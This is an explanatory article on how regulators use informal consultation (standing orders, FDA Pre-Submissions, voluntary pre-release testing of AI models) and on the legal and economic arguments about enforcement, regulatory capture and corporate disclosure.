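# Informal Consultation Between Regulators and AI Developers

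## What informal consultation is and where it is used

Informal consultation is communication between a regulator and a firm that influences what the firm does without a rule, a licence or an adjudicated order (a ruling against a particular party after a trial-like process). Much of the oversight of AI in the United States and Britain works this way. US regulators of cars, medical devices and banks have used similar methods for much longer.

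Two actions by US agencies in 2026 show how informal consultation differs from ordinary regulation. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety standards, proposed to rewrite its brake standard for cars and light trucks. The standard has been in force since 1995 and was written for vehicles with a brake pedal, which driverless vehicles generally lack, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA published the proposal, and anyone could object to it until 27 July. By contrast, on 5 May the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced agreements it had already made with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which let government staff test the companies' AI models before public release. NIST's testing center had by then completed more than 40 evaluations,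 some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

The brake proposal went through notice and comment, the usual US procedure for making rules. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* explains that an agency must generally publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, before it creates, amends or repeals a rule. The agency must then take public comments, consider them, and explain its final choice. A court can strike down the rule if the agency failed to address a serious objection.

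All this takes time. In December 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said that final rules for vehicles without manual controls would come soon, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (*美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确*, 2026). Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, was already carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas. In September NHTSA had opened an inquiry into why Tesla certified the car itself without asking for an exemption. Tesla got an extra 30 days to answer, until 30 October, and there was no further news by early December.

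### The three forms

A **pre-filing conversation** is a meeting or written exchange that takes place before a firm applies for approval or releases a product. For example, before paying for a clinical study, the maker of a heart monitor might ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) whether the study would answer the agency's questions.

A **standing order** is a continuing demand for information that an agency serves on named companies. The main example is NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021, which requires makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes.

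**Negotiated disclosure** is information that a firm gives the government on agreed terms, including who else may see it. Those terms matter a good deal in AI testing because developers frequently give NIST's center versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part. The interagency taskforce that advises on this work drew on more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

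These forms overlap. A developer that gives officials access to an unreleased model is both holding a pre-filing conversation, since the product is not yet out, and making a negotiated disclosure, since an agreement governs the access. Informal consultation also takes place around rulemaking. NHTSA is working with an industry consortium on its first standard for how well an automated system drives. The agency has already tested intersection scenarios at its own site with several companies, which IT之家 notes it has not named. If NHTSA publicly proposes the standard, some of the companies it would bind will already have helped test it.

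### What "informal" can mean

The word "informal" is confusing because its meaning varies. US lawyers call even notice and comment "informal rulemaking", because the law also provides for a rarely used formal kind, as Garvey (2017) explains in *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review*. The FDA describes emails and phone calls as informal but counts a scheduled meeting with written questions as formal. It is easier to ask separately how a requirement came about, how officials gave their advice, and whether anyone has to follow it.

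NHTSA's standing order is compulsory for the companies it lists and is informal only in how it was issued. Congress had already given the agency power to demand reports "by general or special order", so NHTSA could issue the order in June 2021 without notice and comment. It has amended the order three times since. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations, under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

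The order is still subject to some public comment. A separate statute, the Paperwork Reduction Act, requires agencies to get White House approval for the forms they make people fill in, and to invite comments first. When the order's approval came up for renewal in 2026, NHTSA received fourteen comments, four of them from one man. Most supported keeping the order and proposed changes to it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) reports that the agency answered the points it considered relevant and left the order unchanged. NHTSA also plans a rulemaking that would turn the order into an ordinary regulation.

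The FDA's main procedure for early advice on medical devices is the Pre-Submission, or Pre-Sub. The maker sends what FDA's *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025) calls a "formal written request" with specific questions, and the agency replies in writing. If the two sides then meet, the maker drafts minutes and the FDA reviews them. Although the procedure is formal, neither side has to follow the advice. The maker may take another route, though its later application should explain why, and the FDA may raise new questions or turn the application down.

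The FDA's regulation on *Advisory opinions* distinguishes formal advice from informal advice. An advisory opinion states the agency's formal position, which the FDA must generally follow until it amends or revokes the opinion. Other advice from an employee, spoken or written, is ordinarily an "informal communication" that does not bind the agency. The FDA may refuse to give an advisory opinion on a particular product that raises no broader policy question, and many of a device maker's questions are probably of that kind.

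AI companies' promises to government can be entirely informal. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House pledge on internal controls and independent audits, which Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The commitments are only morally binding, so a court cannot enforce them.

An invitation to comment doesn't determine whether a process is formal, either. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to testing how much AI helps people carry out particular tasks. The guide recommends practices, and developers could choose not to follow the final version.

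### The power behind the conversation

How a firm responds to an official's suggestion depends partly on what the official could do next, which varies greatly among the four settings.

US carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale. Its main powers apply after sale, when it can investigate suspected defects and require recalls. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the agency uses crash reports to choose what to investigate.

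A company needs the FDA's clearance or approval before it can sell most medical devices of moderate or high risk, so it has strong reasons to follow the agency's non-binding advice.

Federal examiners can inspect a bank's books and question its managers, and they do so repeatedly. If a bank resists, its supervisor can order it to stop a practice, fine it, or remove its officers. Examiners usually begin with a milder step, such as a "matter requiring attention", which is a written, non-public finding that the bank must correct a problem.

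**AI testing.** The US body in charge of most of this testing opened as the US AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It works with developers through what NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* calls "voluntary agreements". Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests models by agreement, and neither body can block a release.

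The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second American channel. Developers may ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model", one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. If the model is covered, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence, preclearance or permit.

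How voluntary this is in practice is debatable. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*, suggests that taking part may prove "closer to de facto mandatory", because a company that stays out risks its reputation and invites scrutiny on national security grounds. That was a forecast about a new order, and only companies' later conduct can confirm it. It is plausible because developers who talk to CAISSI's testers are dealing with part of the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls.

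### What would count as evidence

Defenders of informal consultation say it is fast and flexible, while critics say it makes regulatory capture more likely and leaves the public uninformed. These claims are hard to test, and they could all be true.

The obvious evidence for **speed and flexibility** is how quickly NHTSA has amended its standing order. The first amendment came within seven weeks of the order, but it mostly moved companies from one electronic form to another, as a footnote in NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) makes clear. The amendment of April 2025 is a better example because it changed which crashes companies must report, and it took effect in under eight weeks. Comparing those weeks with the years that a vehicle standard can take is a bit unfair to rulemaking, since settling how every manufacturer may build a car is a bigger job than collecting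 reports from a list of firms. A fairer test would follow similar products with and without early advice, and see which reached a decision sooner and whether the decisions held up. As for flexibility, it matters what prompts the changes, because an agency that can tighten an order in two months can loosen it just as fast.

**Regulatory capture** occurs when regulation shifts towards the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. It can happen without bribes or bad faith, because officials who hear mostly from companies may come to see a problem as the companies do.

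Evidence of capture has to show that the outcome moved towards the industry's position, that private contact helped to move it, and that the public lost something as a result. Showing that a firm got what it wanted is not enough, since firms sometimes want sensible things. The June 2026 executive order is a hard case to judge. A May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a covered model, some people in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allowed 30, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A large move towards the companies' position that stopped short of what they had asked for is consistent with both capture and ordinary bargaining. To tell which it was, one would want to know what testers could have found in the 60 days that were cut.

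Whether consultation leaves the public uninformed, as critics charge, depends largely on the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records that a US federal agency holds. The act's exemptions include classified records, bank examination reports, and confidential business information, which is material that an agency withholds as commercially sensitive.

An agency's promises when it receives a document matter under the business exemption. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. NHTSA cites that case in its standing order but gives no such assurance. It lets companies claim confidentiality for three items in a crash report and says it intends to publish the rest. The nondisclosure terms in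 the June executive order, by contrast, suggest an assurance of privacy.

Practice elsewhere is also fairly closed. The FDA keeps even the existence of a Pre-Sub confidential, within the limits of FOIA. Under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *21 CFR 10.65*, the agency may hold its meetings in public or in private as it sees fit, but its staff must file any memoranda they write about a pending matter. The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised the voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not release the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and judges which models meet it, with no outside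 check.

Consultations can be more or less secret, so the evidence has to distinguish whether outsiders can learn that a consultation took place, what the parties told each other, and what the firm then changed. It also has to compare confidential consultation with what would realistically happen if the exchange were public. A developer that expected publication might hand over a weaker version of its model, or nothing, so officials would also know less.

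## Arguments for and against informal oversight in law and economics

The best-known case for informal oversight comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They start from the choice every regulator faces between punishing a firm and persuading it. An agency that punishes every breach spends a lot on legal cases and antagonises firms that would have complied if asked. Those firms may then do only the legal minimum and stop volunteering information. But less scrupulous firms will ignore an agency that only persuades.

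### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite propose that regulators begin with persuasion and get tougher only if the firm does not cooperate. They draw the regulator's options as a pyramid. At the wide base, where most cases stay, an official talks to the firm. If that fails, the agency sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and at the top it suspends or revokes the firm's licence. When a firm puts things right, the agency moves back down the pyramid, so even a firm that resisted at first has a reason to start cooperating.

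The upper levels matter even if the agency rarely uses them, because they give the firm a reason to take the conversation seriously. The middle levels matter too. If an agency could only talk to a drug company or close it, the company could reasonably bet that officials would tolerate a lot of misconduct before closing it, because closure would deprive patients of medicines. A modest fine that officials would actually impose might worry the company more.

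Government testing of AI models is at the base of this pyramid. Developers can refuse it, and officials have few stronger measures to use if they do. The Commerce Department's export controls, which were at issue in a dispute with Anthropic in June 2026, are an awkward next step after a refusal because they are drastic and a developer can't easily tell when officials would use them.

Conversation can also settle questions that penalties can't. Rules often contain general words such as "safe" or "reasonable", and somebody has to decide what those words require of a particular product. *Regulatory Conversations* (Black, 2002) describes regulation as "in large part a communicative process" and proposes studying the exchanges in which this happens, using methods that social scientists developed for analysing language. If that is right, an agency that stopped talking privately to firms would still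 have its rulebook, but officials and firms would agree less about how to apply it. Critics can respond that outsiders who read only the published rule may not know what it has come to mean in practice, and that they had no part in deciding.

### When a firm reports bad news

Supporters also expect a cooperative regulator to learn more, since firms talk more freely to officials who don't punish at once. A simple calculation shows when that should hold. Suppose a developer's own tests produce a bad finding, for example that a model is much better at breaking into computer networks than the company expected. Let p be the chance that someone discovers the finding if the company hides it, L the loss the company then suffers for having hidden it, and C the cost of telling the regulator now. A company that cares only about money reports when

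p × L > C.

In a hypothetical case where C is $20 million and L is $100 million, the company reports the finding only if p exceeds 0.2. At p = 0.15, the expected loss from hiding it is $15 million, which is less than C, so the company doesn't report it.

Confidentiality lowers C because customers, competitors and people who might sue don't see the report. It can also lower p. Outside researchers can try to reproduce published findings, and employees can spot omissions in them. If only a few officials receive the report, hardly anyone else can notice what is missing.

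| Arrangement | p | L | C | p × L | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published report | 0.15 | 100 | 20 | 15 | Hides the finding |
| Confidential report, and officials test the model themselves | 0.15 | 100 | 10 | 15 | Reports it |
| Confidential report, and officials rely on the company's tests | 0.05 | 100 | 10 | 5 | Hides it |
| The same, but the company values future dealings at 150 | 0.05 | 250 | 10 | 12.5 | Reports it |

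Confidentiality therefore encourages reporting only if it reduces the cost of telling, C, by a larger proportion than it reduces the chance of discovery, p. In the third row, it halves C but cuts p by two-thirds, so the company has even less reason to report than under publication.

The last row adds future dealings. If the company expects to need the agency's goodwill for years and would lose it if caught hiding a finding, the value of that goodwill is added to L. This is largely why Ayres and Braithwaite trust repeated contact. But officials discourage disclosure when they respond to bad news by questioning the company harder about everything else. If that extra trouble raises C by 5, to 15, the company hides the finding again. A company that is close to bankruptcy, or racing a competitor to release, will also put less value on goodwill several years away.

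L also depends on the agency. Officials who have access to models only by agreement may hesitate to punish a company for hiding something, because they fear losing that access. The inequality also leaves out the company's earlier decision about whether to run the test at all. A company may choose not to run it if it expects a bad result to cause trouble.

### Wu's defence of threats

The agency Ayres and Braithwaite describe usually has a rule to fall back on. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends informal pressure where no suitable rule exists yet. He argues that when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, an agency may do better to warn firms about conduct it dislikes than to make rules based on guesses. He finds informal methods "much harder to justify" in settled industries.

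Wu, a professor at Columbia Law School, defines a threat as a warning of agency action over something a firm is doing or plans to do. It can come in a warning letter, a speech, an interpretation of the law or a private meeting. He excludes ordinary guidelines and reports. Most of the advice the FDA gives device makers before they apply would fall outside this definition. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, prefers a much broader definition, which includes any statement by officials with power over a firm that implies it should change course. Much FDA advice would meet that definition, since the agency can refuse approval.

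Wu thinks that without threats, an agency facing a new industry has two poor options. It can make a rule based on poor information, which will probably last a long time and which firms may delay with lawsuits. Or it can wait while the industry's habits and business models form with nobody representing the public. A threat is quick, and the agency can withdraw it if it turns out to be a mistake.

One of his examples is a 2004 speech by Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Powell told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including users' freedom to reach the applications they chose. The following year, the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls. The company settled within weeks, paid $15,000 and admitted no wrongdoing.

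### Noah and Brito's objections

Lars Noah, a law professor at the University of Florida, attacked such methods in 1997 as "administrative arm-twisting" and restated the argument in *The Little Agency That Could* (2008), drawing on the FDA's record. There he defines arm-twisting as a threat to impose a sanction or withhold a benefit so that a firm will "voluntarily" do something the agency could not directly require.

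Using powers from another field to strengthen voluntary AI testing would supply the upper levels that Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid needs. But it would also fit Noah's definition, because officials would be using one power to obtain something no law lets them demand.

Noah's complaint about judicial review is the best documented. The FDA regularly sends warning letters that allege a violation and set a deadline for correcting it. For drugs and devices, it used to add that it had advised government buyers to stop dealing with the company in the meantime, and few drug makers could afford to lose those sales. A company that gave in lost its chance to contest the allegation. If it sued instead, the FDA argued that the case was premature, and courts generally agreed that a warning letter was not a final decision they could review. Noah found only one case, from 1992, in which a court allowed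 a challenge because of the purchasing freeze.

Licensing gives officials even more power. Procter & Gamble spent more than $200 million and nearly 25 years getting the fat substitute olestra to market. The FDA approved it in January 1996, days before the company's extended patents would have expired, and warned that it would treat the approval as void if the company failed to carry out follow-up studies. Noah argues that the law on food additives did not provide for such a condition, and that Congress had set a separate procedure for withdrawing approvals. The studies may well have been a good idea, but a company in that position had good reason not to contest the condition either way.

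Fear of retaliation may keep other firms quiet. Noah cites a survey from the early 1990s in which 84% of respondents said they had held back potentially legitimate complaints against the FDA. It is less clear whether the agency retaliated. At congressional hearings in 1995, the Democrat John Dingell said that a fuller review of the five cases put forward did not yet support the charge. Noah's argument does not depend on actual retaliation, because a firm that expects it will comply either way.

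In a later article, *Governance by the Backdoor*, Noah extends the objection to requests for measures the FDA could have required formally. The firm may end up taking the same steps either way, but Congress, the courts and the White House lose the chance to check the agency's reasoning.

**Unequal treatment** is harder to identify. The FDA's guidance does not bind its own staff, so companies have to guess how officials will treat them. *Eroding the Rule of Law*, a study of the FCC, describes how the commission often settles several matters with a company at once, such as a merger and an outstanding investigation. Other companies learn little from the result because they can't tell which concession settled which matter. Formal enforcement can be selective too. In 2000 a federal appeals court let the FDA act against one seller of unapproved drugs although the agency had left sellers of very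 similar products alone. Because the enforcement was formal, however, the seller could at least make that comparison before a judge.

Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, argues against Wu that an agency lacking facts does not have to choose between a premature rule and doing nothing. It can hold workshops, open an inquiry, or start a rulemaking and drop it later. The law also allows emergency rules. Brito adds that ignorance is as dangerous when an agency makes threats as when it writes rules, because officials who cannot predict where an industry is heading may push it the wrong way by either method.

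This reply is a strong objection to Wu's claim that there are only two alternatives, but it doesn't fully rebut the case for acting early. An inquiry collects facts without changing what firms do in the meantime. Whether that matters depends on how much harm could happen during the inquiry and how hard it would be to reverse, and Brito says little about either.

His main example is Buckyballs, sets of small, powerful magnets sold as a desk toy for adults. Some children swallowed the magnets and needed surgery. In July 2012 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) wrote to the sellers demanding that they stop. Eleven agreed, but Maxfield & Oberton, which made Buckyballs, did not. CPSC staff contacted the company's major retailers and suggested they take the product off their shelves, and several did. The company submitted a plan on the last day allowed, and the CPSC began formal proceedings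 the next morning. By December the company had gone out of business, before any judge had ruled on whether the magnets were unlawfully dangerous.

Brito takes much of this from the company's founder and presents it as one anecdote. He also relies on the low number of injuries, about one for every 100,000 sets sold, which is little evidence of whether a warning label could have prevented them. The case is better evidence about procedure. Wu had argued that an industry can always refuse and so force the agency to act formally. Maxfield & Oberton refused, but its retailers had no reason to fight on its behalf. The letters to retailers had given Zen Magnets, the other seller that held out, no formal action to challenge. It later challenged the CPSC's formal rule against such magnets, and in *Zen Magnets v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2016) a federal appeals court set the rule aside because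 the agency had not adequately supported it.

### Whether Wu's limits answer the critics

Wu accepts that agencies can abuse threats, and he proposes limits. Agencies should use threats only when uncertainty is high, and replace them with rules as an industry settles. There should also be a presumption against using threats to get around explicit limits that Congress has set on an agency's power. Wu's proposals would rule out some of what Noah describes. Prescription drugs were an established industry by 2008, but the FDA was still regulating much of their advertising through guidelines and had not revised its regulations from the 1960s.

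The agency decides when uncertainty has ended, and it may have reasons to delay that decision. The FDA long resisted proposals to give it a general power to order recalls. A lawyer whom Noah quotes explained in 1984 that the agency expected Congress to attach burdensome procedures to such a power, while companies already complied with nearly all its recall requests. Because the informal method worked, officials were less keen to replace it.

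Informal oversight does sometimes lead to rules. The FCC turned Powell's principles into a policy statement in 2005 and adopted similar rules through notice and comment in 2010, after a court had overturned its attempt to enforce the statement against Comcast, a much larger company than Madison River. Congress authorised the FDA to require studies after a drug's approval, for some drugs in 1997 and more widely in 2007, long after the agency had begun demanding them as a condition of approval. Before then the FDA had done a poor job of making companies carry out the studies they had promised. In both cases the informal practice eventually became law, roughly as Wu would hope, though outsiders had to prompt or complete the change. Giving informal practices a fixed expiry date would meet part of the objection, since officials would have to defend each renewal.

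A time limit on informal oversight does not solve the problem of the missing record. A later rulemaker would want to study the private exchanges from the uncertain period, but outsiders rarely see them. Álvarez Ugarte counted 92 contacts from 2021 that a federal judge described in a lawsuit over the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies. Sixty-seven were emails, calls or meetings, and the public learned about them only because the court had forced the parties to hand over documents. The judge's account was controversial, and the Supreme Court found the evidence insufficient in 2024, but the count still helps show how much of this contact takes place out of public view. Álvarez Ugarte proposes that officials keep records of their communications with companies and regularly disclose them. This would be compatible with Wu's theory and would answer the objection better than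 anything Wu offers.

The limits don't create judicial review either. Outside ordinary administrative law, a firm can sometimes invoke the constitutional right to free speech. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may try to persuade a company to suppress someone's speech but may not coerce it into doing so. Courts still have to decide which officials can coerce and what kinds of threats count. Lakier (2026) takes up both questions. Reid (2026), in *Jawbreaking and Counterboning*, doubts that lawsuits can do much even when an official makes an unlawful threat in public. He relies on the FCC chairman's campaign against broadcasters over the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and he wants companies that carry other people's speech to have a legal duty to refuse such demands. That duty wouldn't help an AI developer under pressure over a cybersecurity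 test, for example, unless the developer could show that the government was trying to suppress speech.

### Four routes to capture

Noah and Brito worry about officials who bully firms, while critics of regulatory capture worry that firms steer officials. Both can happen in the same agency, which might be hard on a small company and accommodating to a large one.

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic economic account, treats regulation as something that industries want and politicians supply in return for votes and money. Suppose a safety rule would cost ten companies $10 million each and benefit 100 million people by $2 each. The public would gain twice what the companies lose, but each company has good reason to spend heavily against the rule, while hardly anyone will campaign for it to gain $2. An industry can also seek regulation that keeps competitors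 out. Companies can do all this without meeting regulators privately, by working through Congress or submitting hundreds of pages during notice and comment. Informal consultation adds to the problem mainly by letting companies make their case with nobody from the other side present.

Officials can also make mistakes because they depend on the firm's information. An AI developer knows how it trained its model, which tests it ran and which results it left out. Even an official with no interest in pleasing the company may reach the company's conclusion if the company chose the evidence. Making the process public does not necessarily solve this. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, a company can overwhelm the agency with technical material that public-interest groups can't afford to answer.

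Tai (2025) presents a formal model of an agency that relies on outside information. An official whose policy preferences differ from the elected leader's can sometimes induce the outsider to produce better information than the leader could get. The leader may therefore benefit from delegating to that official, and disclosure patterns that look like signs of capture may help protect the decision from pressure on politicians. Where the agency itself is at risk, stricter ethics rules may work better than more transparency. The result is a reason to be careful about inferring capture from outward signs, but Tai applies the model to FDA drug approval only as an illustration and does not show that the FDA is free of capture.

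Regulators can also be captured through a **shared outlook**. James Kwak, in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), argued that regulators are more likely to accept a view when it comes from people they regard as members of their own group, as having higher status, or as part of their social circle. A financial regulator might come to see complicated new products as progress because the clever people he deals with see them that way. This route is the most relevant to informal consultation, because such an outlook would form through repeated friendly meetings. It is also the hardest to detect, because the official would sincerely believe his reasons and would give the same ones if he had reached the view independently.

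The **revolving door** is the movement of staff between agencies and industry. Officials who hope for a job at a company may go easy on it, and former officials may get their calls answered sooner by their old agency. But officials might also impress future employers by being demanding and mastering difficult rules, because firms would then want someone who knows how to satisfy those rules. Agencies that test AI models need people with recent technical experience, and many of those people have worked for developers. A ban on hiring them would reduce one risk of capture but make officials more dependent on what companies tell them. Researchers have tested some of these predictions statistically, mostly in older fields such as banking and medicine.

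### Proving capture and guarding against it

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the book in which Kwak's essay appeared, thought scholars had been too quick to allege capture. They ask anyone who alleges it to state what the public interest required, in a form that evidence could disprove. The accuser must also show that there was a shift from that interest towards the industry's, that the industry intended it, and that the industry did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

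The requirement of intent fits Stigler's account well but shared outlook poorly, because officials can absorb an industry's assumptions without anyone intending it. A strict reading of the standard would therefore miss some of what Kwak describes.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture. Regulation is weakly captured when industry influence makes it worse but the public is still better off than with none. It is strongly captured when the public would be better off if it were abolished or replaced entirely. Showing that developers softened a voluntary AI testing arrangement would therefore not show that the public would be better off without it.

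The main study of capture in AI policy, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), inevitably falls well short of this standard of proof. It draws on interviews with 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which problems policymakers take up, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Ten pointed to industry influence over academic research, and nine to companies' management of information. Seven described officials deferring to people of high status in the industry, which is close to Kwak's idea. The experts worried chiefly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasized some aims too heavily.

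These interviews show where informed people think influence occurs. They don't measure how much that influence changed policy, and the 17 interviewees, whom researchers chose for their expertise, are not a representative sample. The interviews do suggest that it would be a mistake to look only at private meetings. If companies have already shaped which risks officials consider important before a meeting takes place, documenting the meeting well may make little difference.

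Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that their approach carried a risk of capture. The regular contact and trust that allow an official and a firm to cooperate can also allow them to strike bargains at the public's expense. Their remedy, which they call tripartism, is to bring in a public-interest group. The group gets all the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiations, and the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. Other groups can compete for the role, so a group that becomes too friendly with the firm may lose it.

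This would be difficult to arrange for AI testing, because the group would need people who can judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities is any good, and some of them might need security clearances. The group would also affect both sides of the disclosure inequality. A capable outsider raises p, the chance that someone notices a hidden finding, but a developer that fears leaks faces a higher cost of reporting, C. In the third row of the table, a group that raised p from 0.05 to 0.15 would persuade the company to report only if fear of leaks did not push C to 15 or more.

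## FDA meetings before a device application: the procedure and the agency's figures

The FDA answers thousands of Pre-Subs a year under a written procedure and publishes figures on how quickly it replies, so outsiders can study this kind of private advice more closely than most. The FDA's May 2025 guidance sets out the current procedure. It covers Pre-Subs and several other kinds of meeting, which the agency together calls the Q-Submission programme.

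In a hypothetical example, a company has built AI software that marks suspected bleeding on head CT scans for a radiologist to check. It plans to apply through the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Before paying for a large study, it wants to know whether the FDA would accept the study's design.

### Preparing the request

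Any company planning an application can ask for a Pre-Sub, and a consultant can handle the request for it. Asking is voluntary and currently free, but the FDA estimates that a Q-Submission takes 137 hours to prepare on average.

In the package, the company describes the device and the patients it is for, lists its earlier dealings with the FDA, names the type of application it plans to submit, and provides background and its questions. A company that wants a meeting as well as a written answer also includes a draft agenda, a list of attendees and at least three possible dates.

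The CT company might ask whether 900 scans from three hospitals that supplied none of the training data are enough to test the software. It could also ask whether the main measure of accuracy is suitable for its proposed study, in which 15 radiologists would read the same scans with and without the software. Finally, it might ask whether its plan to retrain the model every six months on scans from new machines is acceptable.

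That last item is a **predetermined change control plan**. A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new application. Under a 2022 law, the FDA can authorise a plan for future changes along with the device, and the company can then make any change within the plan without applying again. The CT company's plan might allow retraining as long as the new version still finds at least 92% of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. The FDA can add its own performance requirements, and can require the company to notify it if the device doesn't work as intended. The agency strongly recommends discussing such plans in a Pre-Sub. That discussion may influence versions of the software that no FDA reviewer will examine individually.

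All three questions ask the FDA to respond to a specific proposal, as the agency prefers. It discourages open-ended questions, such as how to design a study, and questions about whether it will clear the device. It also won't review a company's results before the application, although the company can ask how to interpret unclear preliminary findings. Without these limits, companies could easily use a Pre-Sub to get a free review of their application before submitting it.

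The FDA recommends no more than three or four substantial topics per request, and says the most effective requests have at most seven to ten questions. It counts a statistical plan, the endpoints of a clinical study and a change control plan as one topic each, so the CT company should probably save harder questions about cybersecurity for a later request. The agency also recommends having only one request open per device, because its answer to one may affect its answer to another.

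Some questions don't need a Pre-Sub. A company can email or phone about deadlines, general policy or the meaning of a guidance document. It can also ask anything a reviewer could answer from experience, without background material or help from colleagues. For example, the maker of a spinal screw that falls entirely within existing FDA guidance could email to ask whether there are other tests it should know about. The CT company's question about its 900 scans does need a Pre-Sub, because somebody has to study the proposal before answering.

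### From acceptance to minutes

Within 15 days of receiving the request, FDA staff check that it has a specific purpose, a description of the device and focused questions about a planned application. They also check that the questions don't concern an application already under review, since those questions go through separate channels. If something is missing, the FDA puts the request on hold and restarts the clock when the company supplies it. About 1% of requests fail this first check.

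The FDA and the company should agree on a meeting date by day 30. If they haven't, an FDA manager contacts the company by day 40. The FDA's written answer is due by day 70 or five days before the meeting, whichever is sooner. The meeting usually takes place between days 70 and 75 and normally lasts an hour. A company that is satisfied with the written answer can cancel the meeting.

If the FDA replies that three hospitals are too few because none uses older scanners, the company could use the meeting to ask whether one more hospital would be enough. It shouldn't bring a new study design and expect an immediate opinion, since reviewers would not have had time to read it.

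The company drafts the minutes and has 15 days to send them in. The minutes summarise the points of agreement and disagreement without attributing remarks to individuals, and nobody may record the meeting. If the FDA wants changes, it aims to return an edited version within 30 days. That version becomes final 15 days later unless the company objects to how it describes a significant issue. If the company objects, the two sides hold a call, after which the FDA has 15 days to finalise the minutes, noting whether the disagreement was resolved. The call covers only the accuracy of the minutes. A company that disputes the advice itself can file a follow-up request if both sides think more discussion would help.

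Even without a dispute, a company that meets the FDA on day 75 may not have final minutes until about day 135. The company writes the first draft, which saves the agency work and gives the company some influence over how the minutes describe the meeting, but the FDA decides the final wording.

### How far the FDA commits itself

The CT company is free to stay with three hospitals, but interviews with regulated firms suggest that companies that need an agency's approval usually follow its non-binding advice.

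The FDA intends to stand by its advice if the application matches what the company described and no important new issue has come up. It may change its advice if, for example, new research reveals a risk, medical practice changes, or the company alters the device or its intended use. If the CT company decided to have its software dismiss normal scans without a radiologist looking at them, it could no longer rely on advice about a study of radiologists using the software. When the FDA does change its advice, staff are supposed to acknowledge the change, document the reasons and get a manager's agreement.

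This is a fairly serious commitment for non-binding advice, but the advice can become outdated. If the study has not begun after a year, the company should check that the FDA still holds the same view. The company also cannot treat the FDA's silence on a subject as approval. If it did not ask about cybersecurity, for example, reviewers may still demand more information about it later.

Inconsistent advice seems to be enough of a problem that the FDA and industry have negotiated a remedy. Under the draft terms in the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*, companies that think they have received inconsistent advice could ask for a supervisor's review, starting in fiscal year 2028.

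### What outsiders can see

The FDA keeps Pre-Subs confidential, so before the device reaches the market, the public will probably not know that the CT company has spoken to the agency. FOIA covers the minutes and other meeting materials, but it is hard to request them without knowing that the meeting took place.

After clearing a device, the FDA normally publishes a summary of the device's intended use and the main tests. A reader might learn from the summary that the company tested its software on scans from four hospitals, but probably wouldn't learn that the company had first proposed three. To find that out, the reader would have to request the Pre-Sub file.

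Companies had still not submitted minutes by 30 June 2026 for 50 of the 2,015 meetings requested in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026). The FDA's written answers exist for those meetings, but any compromise reached during the discussion may not have been recorded. Such gaps can matter. Congressional investigators, for example, criticised the FDA for failing to document many of its contacts with the maker of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm.

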